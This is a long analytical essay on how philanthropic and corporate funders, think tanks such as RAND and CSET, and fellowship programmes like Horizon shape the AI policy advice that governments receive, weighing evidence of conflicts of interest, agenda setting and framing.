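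Egeland and Pelopidas nevertheless conclude that funders have the most influence when they choose whom and what to support. The same foreign ministry funded work by advocates of gradual arms control, hoping to draw attention away from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, NATO administrators agreed to stall funding for research on nuclear winter, the theory that a nuclear war would disastrously cool the climate, although scientists had not yet settled the question. An analyst who is paid to write a report on gradual arms control may believe all of it, but officials are still worse informed because nobody could afford to write one on the ban treaty.

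There is less evidence on hiring. Several people told the researchers that they had left their jobs because they lacked intellectual freedom, and those who remain in a field presumably fit its funders' views better than those who leave. But the interviews cannot show how many candidates were never hired.

Funders can also change which organizations survive by losing interest. According to the Wilson Center, the W. Alton Jones, Ford, Hewlett and MacArthur foundations all stopped funding nuclear risk work, mostly because they saw little progress. MacArthur, which announced its exit in 2021, had been one of only two large foundations working on nuclear policy. Egeland and Pelopidas expect its departure to give arms companies and governments more influence, even though MacArthur did not intend to help them.

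Thirteen interviews can show how influence happens but not how often. The sample may also be biased, because Egeland and Pelopidas found some interviewees through others, and people who have quarrelled with an employer may be more willing to talk. The researchers say they have made the influence of funders plausible but have not proved it. Their interviewees disagreed about remedies. One said having several donors with conflicting interests forced analysts to water everything down to a bland consensus, while another said it gave them more freedom.

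These routes can also affect AI policy, where a small group that lives from grant to grant has the same reasons to keep its donors happy. One nuclear analyst said that all the funders on their topic had broadly the same view, whereas in AI policy some large donors fear a catastrophe and others sell the technology. An AI group that loses one kind of donor may therefore be able to turn to the other. Groups that work on catastrophic risk have less choice, because most of their philanthropic money comes from one source.

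### The largest funder of AI safety work

The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a compilation of public figures and estimates, puts its AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million, a little over 70 percent of the roughly $550 million listed for all donors. Coefficient Giving expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, but other donors' giving is growing faster, so on the bulletin's figures its share would fall to about 56 percent. These figures are rough because they count some money twice and leave out what governments and companies spend on their own safety work.

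Two of Open Philanthropy's best-known recipients advise the US government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy paid to set up in 2019. RAND is a much older and larger research organization that works mainly for federal agencies. Most of the amounts below come from the funder's grant pages. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records the largest renewal for CSET, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) copies one entry from the funder's database. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports the May 2023 grant.

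| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | General support, over three years | Good Ventures |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
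| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity | Politico |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training, research, graduate school, China centre | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
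| September 2025 | RAND | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing | Longterm Wiki |

The grants come to about $102 million for CSET and $47 million for RAND. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy praised CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support anyway. After he became head of RAND, it gave RAND several gifts to spend at his discretion. Such gifts give a funder less control over topics, so its influence depends more on which leader it chooses to support.

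Critics think this money has steered Washington towards remote dangers. Politico reported that in April 2023, the month of the first RAND gift in the table, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a proposal to require licences for advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench a few leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended several of the RAND gifts, sat on Anthropic's board when the article was published.

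All the organizations rejected the criticism. RAND told Politico that it has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes" and that the 2023 gifts did not affect its recommendations. CSET said it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, called the idea of a financial motive "misguided" and said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Levine added that licensing would mostly burden large companies, and that many of the grantees did not share Open Philanthropy's concerns about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

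Another weakness of the financial explanation is that Alstott and Matheny were promoting licensing, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed in June 2023. It is more plausible that the funder and its grantees shared a worldview. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly for his outlook, and he needed no instructions to act on it. But the two may not have agreed about regulation at first, since in 2019 Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might draw "premature regulatory attention" to AI. Politico documented payments, appointments and timing, but no case in which Open Philanthropy changed a finding at RAND or CSET.

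RAND's guidelines may well stop a donor from editing a report, but Congress cannot learn from them whether the donor would have supported RAND under a different head, or what RAND would have studied without the money. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year, about 71 percent of it from federal agencies and about 19 percent from foundations and other contributions. The size of this budget is only partly reassuring, because a team that studies AI could depend on philanthropy far more than RAND as a whole does. The federal share creates a separate dependence, because the government is RAND's client as well as its main funder.

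In its defence, CSET argues that the type of funding matters. Its director, Dewey Murdick, said in a CSET statement that long-term money lets researchers work on the most important topics without "being wedded to short-term project deliverables". The nuclear interviews partly support this. One analyst felt safer because the main funder could not easily withdraw its money. However, this protection weakens as a grant nears its end.

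Coefficient Giving concedes part of the critics' case. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it wrote that it and Good Ventures held a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and it invited other donors to correct their blind spots. As examples, it wrote that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures, and that it had itself been slow to expand its support for technical safety research. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, which is hard to arrange when one donor provides most of the total. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* reported in late 2024 that some non-American think tanks refuse the money altogether to avoid appearing under American influence.

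Coefficient Giving has also become more active in deciding which organizations exist. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its 2026 recruitment post, describes looking for gaps in the field, recruiting founders to fill them and helping the new organizations start. One example is a project to grade AI companies on safety. This may be a sensible way to get neglected work done, but a government could hear the same recommendation from several new groups and mistake one funder's judgment for several independent ones.

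Groups outside the funder's plans may still find money elsewhere. The investor Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include legal restrictions on AI development, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It gave about $35 million in 2025, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spent.

### AI companies and their staff as donors

OpenAI pays some of the organizations that advise governments about its industry. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects in the United States, Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. The projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, noted that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum. They include the Tax Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Progressive Policy Institute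 and the conservative American Enterprise Institute. One grant supports the commission on AI and the American workforce that the American Enterprise Institute runs with the Urban Institute.

The average grant is about $71,000 in cash, too little to make a large think tank dependent on OpenAI. It could still pay for a report that nobody would otherwise write, and OpenAI chose which proposals to fund. More than 400 people and organizations responded to its call for proposals, which asked them to test, challenge or build on ideas that OpenAI published in April. Two of the winning projects will examine a "right to AI", which would presumably bring AI companies more users. None of the 14 summaries mentions licensing for AI developers or legal liability for the harm their models cause.

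Not every project OpenAI selected is convenient for it, however. The Institute for Security and Technology will develop criteria for when a self-improving AI system is dangerous enough to require a coordinated response. OpenAI also says that it wants independent groups to challenge its assumptions. The rejected applications would show whether it turned down harsher proposals or received few of them. The projects' results are due in 2027, so nobody can yet compare them with OpenAI's positions.

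A much larger sum is coming from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the foundation, which gave nothing in this area in 2025, will give $250 million in 2026 to what the foundation calls AI resilience, including biosecurity and the safety of AI models. These figures make it the third-largest donor on the bulletin's list.

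Donations from Anthropic's founders could eventually exceed all of this. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated in March 2026 that these pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion if Anthropic went public at its February valuation of $380 billion. Other staff have also made pledges, and in February the company began letting current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares. Much of this money may go to global health or other causes, and the pledges are not legally binding.

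Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led the latest revision of the policy, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could still reduce its future income by publishing a damaging report if its donors hold their wealth in the company.

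Transformer expects the money to favour groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible over groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a funder might also turn PauseAI down because it considers a pause unachievable or the group ineffective, and a single refusal isn't enough to tell which motive was behind it. The evidence that Anthropic shares influence funding decisions would be stronger if donors who hold them consistently rejected groups that donors with similar beliefs but no shares supported.

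### Larry Ellison and the Tony Blair Institute

The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, is both a think tank and a consultancy that advises governments on technology. Democracy for Sale's *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair* reports that the personal foundation of Oracle founder Larry Ellison has given or pledged the institute at least £257 million since 2021. With Ellison's support, the institute has grown to more than 900 staff. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET came to about $102 million.

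Oracle has a commercial interest in how governments store and share their data. In February 2025 Blair introduced Ellison by video link at a summit in Dubai (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025, *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*). In their conversation, Ellison urged governments to combine their data for use by AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*).

The investigation includes accounts from insiders, which the reporting on RAND and CSET lacks. The newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale interviewed 29 current and former staff, most of whom asked for anonymity. According to Agência Pública's version, the staff described joint retreats with Oracle and a willingness to engage in "tech sales" to governments under the guise of consultancy. A former senior adviser said the institute's role was to sell Ellison's products to developing countries,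 and called the institute and Oracle "inseparable".

If these accounts are right, some governments mistook a sales pitch for independent advice. It is unclear from them how far Ellison changed Blair's views. Blair's government passed a law to introduce national identity cards in 2006, so his enthusiasm for government databases long predates the donations since 2021. Ellison may have paid to promote views Blair already held. An investigator could learn more by comparing the institute's advice before and after 2021, or by checking whether governments it advised bought from Oracle more often than similar governments it did not advise.

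The public case that donors have changed the advice governments receive on AI rests on ties, timing and, for the Blair institute, staff testimony. Nobody has yet measured an effect comparable to the funding effect found in drug trials. CSET might be a good first case to study because its donors have become more varied since 2019 while its subject has stayed the same. Reviewers who did not know the dates or the donors could judge whether its conclusions had shifted relative to the evidence.

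### What evaluators and research groups accept

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has one of the stricter donation policies. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". The stated rule would allow donations from ordinary employees, but METR says it has been much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have no published conflict-of-interest policies on donations from the staff of leading AI companies.

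Transformer has its own conflict of interest here because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which the article discloses. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, doesn't accept corporate money from frontier AI developers and currently doesn't accept personal donations from their employees. Its policy on employee donations is stricter than METR's stated rule.

CSET relies on donors who agree to respect its independence. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Google's charitable arm among donors of $1 million to $10 million, and Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI among smaller ones. CSET staff must report outside interests to their managers, who can take them off a project. This rule is better suited to individual conflicts, such as a researcher owning Nvidia shares, than to the centre's own interest in further donations from Nvidia.

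The case for taking company money is strongest for a group that would otherwise depend on one foundation. Epoch AI has received grants from Coefficient Giving, so income from AI companies gives it a second source with different interests. An evaluator can less easily take company money, because its findings are about those companies. An evaluator that refuses direct gifts must still decide what to do about indirect ones. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy both advise wealthy donors, and either could recommend that an Anthropic shareholder support an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models.

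## Advisers placed inside government

A donor can reach officials more directly by paying for an adviser to work in their office than by funding a think tank and hoping they read its reports. Officials welcome these advisers because they cost the office little and understand things that the permanent staff don't. The advisers also draft memos, brief the head of the office and suggest which outside experts to call, so they have many opportunities to introduce or correct a bias.

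### Who pays the adviser

In a fellowship, an outside programme selects someone, pays them and helps them find a temporary place in a government office. In a secondment, an employer lends the government a member of its staff. American agencies can borrow people from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The lending organization may bear the cost, or the government may reimburse it.

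The second arrangement brought Ben Buchanan to the White House from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Jason Matheny, CSET's former director, hired him under the Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan became one of the main designers of limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Dustin Moskovitz, CSET's main donor, had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. Since taxpayers covered his salary, any influence from CSET's donors more plausibly came from Matheny choosing a former colleague than from Buchanan's pay.

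Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid several people while they worked in the White House science office. Winters (2022) pointed out in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt was also heavily invested in AI companies.

It is hard to know how common these arrangements are. In a July 2024 letter, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cited a government audit showing that agencies need not report assignments under the Act to the federal personnel office. The National Science Foundation had asked for money to help support 1,630 such positions without saying which organizations the people came from. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had carried out much of Biden's AI policy, since agencies had met its early deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. But the letter did not show this, and existing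 employees could have done the work.

### How the Horizon Institute began and grew

The best-known AI fellowship comes from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, helped launch CSET after a few months as a contractor for OpenAI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he traced the fellowship to his recruiting for CSET, when he found that technical experts without policy experience were risky to hire and had few ways to get that experience. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, incubated the project and provided almost $3 million for the first fellows in 2022. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit.

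Politico counted more than a dozen Horizon AI fellows in Washington in October 2023. By July 2026 the programme had more than 100 current and former fellows, according to the call for applications in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon also offers career advice and runs workshops, including one advertised in Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) that Horizon organized with the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation.

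Pay has also risen, from a base salary of $105,000 for most fellows in 2023 to $130,000 for the 2027 cohort, or at least $190,000 for the new senior fellows. A separate programme sends experienced people to the executive branch to work on AI security. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, lists salaries from $170,000, and from $250,000 for senior fellows. In 2023 Zwetsloot warned against paying fellows so much that they would be unwilling to take government salaries afterwards. The new programme is meant to fill urgent gaps, but it may face that problem.

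Horizon's original donors have become harder to identify. Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both organizations manage accounts through which individual donors recommend grants, so the listing doesn't show who gave the money. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money. Zwetsloot said it refuses donors who want to influence specific policies.

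### From application to permanent job

Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy have denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. However, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico's October 2023 investigation, found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that listed people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts" among the candidates the fellowship would consider. The same document said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By the time of the investigation, the wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page.

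The document shows that the funder thought an interest in catastrophic risk was relevant when the programme began. It doesn't show that Horizon rejected anyone for lacking that interest. The wording may have disappeared because the policy changed or because it looked bad. Horizon could help settle this by surveying applicants' views after making its decisions and publishing how the views of successful and unsuccessful applicants differed.

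Training is part-time, mostly remote, and lasts about ten weeks. Fellows learn how the government works and how to write for policymakers, and they finish with a weekend in Washington where they meet dozens of experts. Horizon says it does not teach policy positions, but its choice of speakers could still matter, because a fellow who needs a quick answer for a senator six months later will probably call someone they already know.

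Fellows then choose which offices to approach, and Horizon provides introductions, feedback on applications and interview practice. Nearly all fellows find a place. Horizon says it does not direct anyone to particular congressional offices, but free staff can still change an office's priorities. A senator who can get a free expert on AI but not on housing may do more on AI, whatever the expert believes.

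Once a fellow starts, the host office assigns and supervises their work. This is Horizon's main safeguard, and it should stop a fellow from openly pursuing a private agenda. It works less well against slanted technical advice, because an office that needs a fellow's expertise in AI is likely to have trouble checking the fellow's judgment.

Horizon's choice of fellows can affect government after the fellowship ends. Horizon reports that over 90 percent of former fellows moved into full-time policy or government jobs, and the Senate Commerce Committee hired its own AI fellow. Fellows hired by the government no longer depend on Horizon for a salary, but if the programme had favoured people with certain beliefs, some of them would now hold permanent posts.

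### The conflict-of-interest charge

Politico found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. A fellow in the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal had come directly from OpenAI. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI with technology executives. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress.

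Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft laws or teach lawmakers about subjects in which their backers might gain. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that Horizon's role helped hide the programme's ties and called for full disclosure.

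Stretton's principle is reasonable, but calling all the fellows the industry's staffers is inaccurate. Most were not on loan from a company, and their salaries came from a foundation, though one with financial and personal ties to AI companies. Blumenthal's office is closer to Stretton's description, because its fellow had just left OpenAI and the senator was proposing to license advanced AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on that plan, only that the senator made his own decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also urged Congress to adopt licensing, so Blumenthal could have got the idea without a fellow. Zwetsloot has said that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies.

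Other offices said their fellows had limited roles. Young's spokesperson said the office's biosecurity fellow did little work on AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior aides always supervised the fellow in his office.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also fund technology fellows in Congress. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces its 16th cohort, 15 technologists who will advise congressional offices on subjects from AI and export controls to energy. These programmes show that outside funding is normal in Congress, but that doesn't answer Stretton, whose rule would apply equally to a TechCongress or AAAS fellow whose funder had a stake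 in the work. Horizon attracted more suspicion partly because its first funder had a well-known view about which AI risks matter most.

### Fellows and export controls

In 2025 the Washington Examiner looked for Horizon's influence on the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks to do the most good, support these limits because they fear dangerous uses of AI. The article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, quoted Horizon's profiles of two fellows. One had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other had researched the effect of export controls on combined AI and biological risks at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls. Both got offers to stay in government.

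The report also said that the office of Republican senator Jim Banks, while hosting a Horizon fellow, worked with Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top chips. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

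Two fellows clearly worked on export controls, but this doesn't show that they changed anything. An employee of the bureau that runs export controls will naturally study them. Banks may have wanted a tougher policy before the fellow arrived, since national security hawks support these controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Warren's office could have proposed the letters itself.

Horizon told the Examiner that it does not take policy positions, that fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that host organizations direct all of their work. A source close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls or effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation or apocalyptic claims about AI. The Examiner counted nine fellows who had worked for Republican offices in Congress and six who had worked for Democratic ones. This split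 is good evidence against party bias but weak evidence against bias on export controls, which have supporters in both parties.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

A think tank can also influence policy from outside, especially if it employs people who recently worked in government. RAND's president, Matheny, and its researcher Jeff Alstott both came to RAND from the Biden White House. They stayed close to the administration as it prepared Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers of powerful AI models to report to the government on their training and safety tests, and companies with large computing clusters to report the clusters.

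That month, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that the organization's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a coming White House action. Politico obtained a recording of a meeting at which some RAND employees worried about the organization's AI work. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon said it was not unusual for a think tank to be so close to government, but that RAND's links to effective altruism and its money from Open Philanthropy had raised eyebrows.

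RAND accepted that it had been involved but disputed how much. A spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contained the reporting rules. An AI researcher quoted by Liberty Nation said that by proposing key provisions, RAND had gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation". Drafting gives an adviser more power than commenting because busy officials, though free to reject the drafted definitions and thresholds, may keep ones they would never have thought of themselves.

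In September 2024, Cruz sent RAND a letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, demanding documents and a detailed account of its role. It mixes established facts with inferences and accusations:

| Cruz's claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the order | RAND acknowledged recommending provisions. Politico reported substantial drafts. "Outsized" is Cruz's judgment. |
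| The order contains all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony | Alstott testified six weeks before Biden signed the order. A match could mean that RAND persuaded the White House, or that they already agreed. |
| Open Philanthropy is "the charitable arm of these AI companies" | This is wrong. It mainly gave away Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, though it had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. |
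| RAND's ties to AI companies help explain its work on the order | Matheny joined a trust that oversees Anthropic in September 2023. The letter gives no evidence that Anthropic directed RAND's advice. |
| Section 4 was a plan to control speech | The provisions that the letter describes concern safety standards and reports to the government. They do not tell companies which opinions to allow. |
| RAND had helped the administration censor social media | RAND had federal contracts to research misinformation. The letter does not connect them to the removal of any post. |

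In 2023, RAND denied that funders influenced its recommendations. It also said that it had reviewed Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust for conflicts and that he had no financial interest in the company. These replies address pressure and personal gain, but not how much of RAND's text remained in the order. To find out, an investigator could compare RAND's drafts with earlier White House drafts and the final version. If the reporting rules first appeared in RAND's text, it would be reasonable to attribute them to RAND, though they might still have been good rules.

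### How to measure a fellow's effect

Most of the published figures about Horizon concern careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, drew on interviews with fellows and others in the policy world. It reported that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service, and that all the fellows interviewed thought Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter the field. Founders Pledge still considered it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, and did not measure any effect on policy.

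A researcher could estimate the effect of Horizon's fellows by comparing offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one but failed to get one. The second group exists because most fellows receive more than one offer. The comparison would cover both groups' bills, letters and hearing witnesses before and after the fellows arrived. It would be more reliable than comparing offices that have fellows with all offices that don't, because a senator who wants an AI fellow is probably already interested in AI. It would still be imperfect, since fellows may prefer the offices that are already most active, and the small number of placements would make modest effects hard to detect.

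Comparing Horizon's fellows with TechCongress's could help separate the effect of expertise from that of a funder's outlook. If both groups made their offices more active on AI in similar ways, expertise would be the likely cause. If only the offices with Horizon fellows shifted their attention to catastrophic risks, a more likely explanation would be how Horizon selects its fellows or the network it gives them. The researcher would still have to judge whether that shift moved the offices closer to what the evidence supported or further from it.

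### Who would advise instead

According to Founders Pledge, less than 1 percent of new AI PhDs enter government. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (2026) reports that the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence had lost about a third of its staff in a year, as the White House was giving it new work on AI. Zwetsloot argues that government offices need their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. He would prefer permanent staff and hopes fellowships like Horizon's will eventually become unnecessary.

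Industry leaders can already reach the president directly. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks played key roles in persuading the president not to sign an order on AI that May. Sacks also co-chairs the president's science council. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate power, counted only one scientist among the council's first 13 appointees in *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026). A congressional office that gave up its fellow would probably hear more from industry leaders like these.

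That is a good reason to keep fellowships, but a fellow with a mild bias can sometimes mislead an office more than a lobbyist with a strong one. The office's staff know that Meta's lobbyist works for Meta, but they may never have heard of the fellow's funder. The disclosure that Skaggs asked for would reduce this problem with few drawbacks, and the office would keep its expert.

The government could also pay for temporary experts itself. Tech Force, a federal programme that began in 2025, brings technologists into agencies for limited periods, and the White House has told the personnel office to use it to hire more cybersecurity staff. The same office must create a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies can call on. A public salary would remove the private funder, but members of the reserve who kept jobs at AI companies would still have an employer with a stake in their advice.

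## Which AI risks are put before governments, and how they are framed

An adviser who works at an AI company could answer every question accurately and still affect policy by suggesting which questions an agency asks. This is agenda setting, or influence over which problems officials consider. Framing affects how officials see those problems, by presenting them so that some causes, victims or remedies stand out over others. For example, a campaign group might set the agenda by persuading a Senate committee to hold a hearing on AI and jobs, but the witnesses might then frame lost jobs as losses the country must accept to stay ahead of China.

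### One fact, four policies

Suppose tests show that a new AI model can find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Four brokers could each brief a minister on this result without saying anything false:

| Frame | What the broker stresses | Policies that then look attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A later model might shut down a power grid or escape its developer's control | Licences for developers, tests before release |
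| Present harm | Criminals could use this model to break into hospitals | Liability for developers, money for hospital security |
| Contest with China | A Chinese developer may soon have the same ability | Limits on chip exports, contracts for domestic developers |
| Threat to innovation | Software companies could use the model to find and repair their own flaws | Voluntary standards, no delay to the release |

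How a risk is framed does not determine the policy on its own. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies regularly tell American policymakers to avoid regulating AI so that the country can win an "arms race" with China. Supporters of export controls cite the same rivalry as a reason to restrict what Nvidia may sell. Appeals to rivalry with China can therefore lead to fewer rules for one company and more for another, and officials can seldom check what either side tells them about Chinese plans.

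Companies that sell AI to the military have their own reasons to use this frame. *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*, an opinion essay in Oxford Political Review, says that the chief executive of Scale AI, which lists the US Army and Air Force among its clients, reportedly briefed a congressional committee on China twice. The essay objects that news reports introduce such people first as experts, which makes it easy to forget that they are also selling something.

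### What 17 expert interviews found

Most information about how AI companies influence policy is private, so Wei and colleagues asked people who had seen it happen. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, mostly in the United States, with current and former congressional staff, academics, think tank experts and grantmakers. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts considered a channel of influence important:

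| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Companies stress some problems, data or viewpoints over others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials and meet them at dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or share it selectively | 9 |
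| Status | Officials defer to technical skill or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or their outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies or their executives give money or favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay the work of bodies such as standards committees | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more than they can read | 1 |

The experts also discussed other channels, such as hiring former officials and advertising to the public. Wei and colleagues count framing as part of agenda setting, so we can't tell from the 15 interviews with experts which of the two worried them more.

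An AI ethics researcher said that the focus on text and image generation let police, military and surveillance uses of AI go ignored. Others worried that companies' own safety policies were becoming the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. A congressional office can lose such an argument even if its concern was sound.

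The same staffer thought that adding technical experts to congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. If that is right, fellows could moderate what their offices propose, whatever they believe about catastrophe.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against their competitors, although critics suspected this when RAND's staff promoted licensing. One think tank economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

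The numbers in the table are a rough guide to what informed people worried about in early 2024. They don't measure how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. The researchers found interviewees through lists, searches and referrals, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. The study covered only corporate influence, so it cannot show whether foundations set the agenda more or less than companies do. This limit matters because RAND, where the lead author was a fellow, paid for the study with gifts from its donors, and critics have accused RAND itself of promoting a donor's priorities.

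### Counting capture in news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to count examples of industry influence in the news. They reported 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 articles. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

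Two members of the team read each article and looked for 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. They found none in 11 articles. In 49 articles they also found arguments that they thought served to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to national interest. Appeals to competitiveness came after that, appearing in 12.

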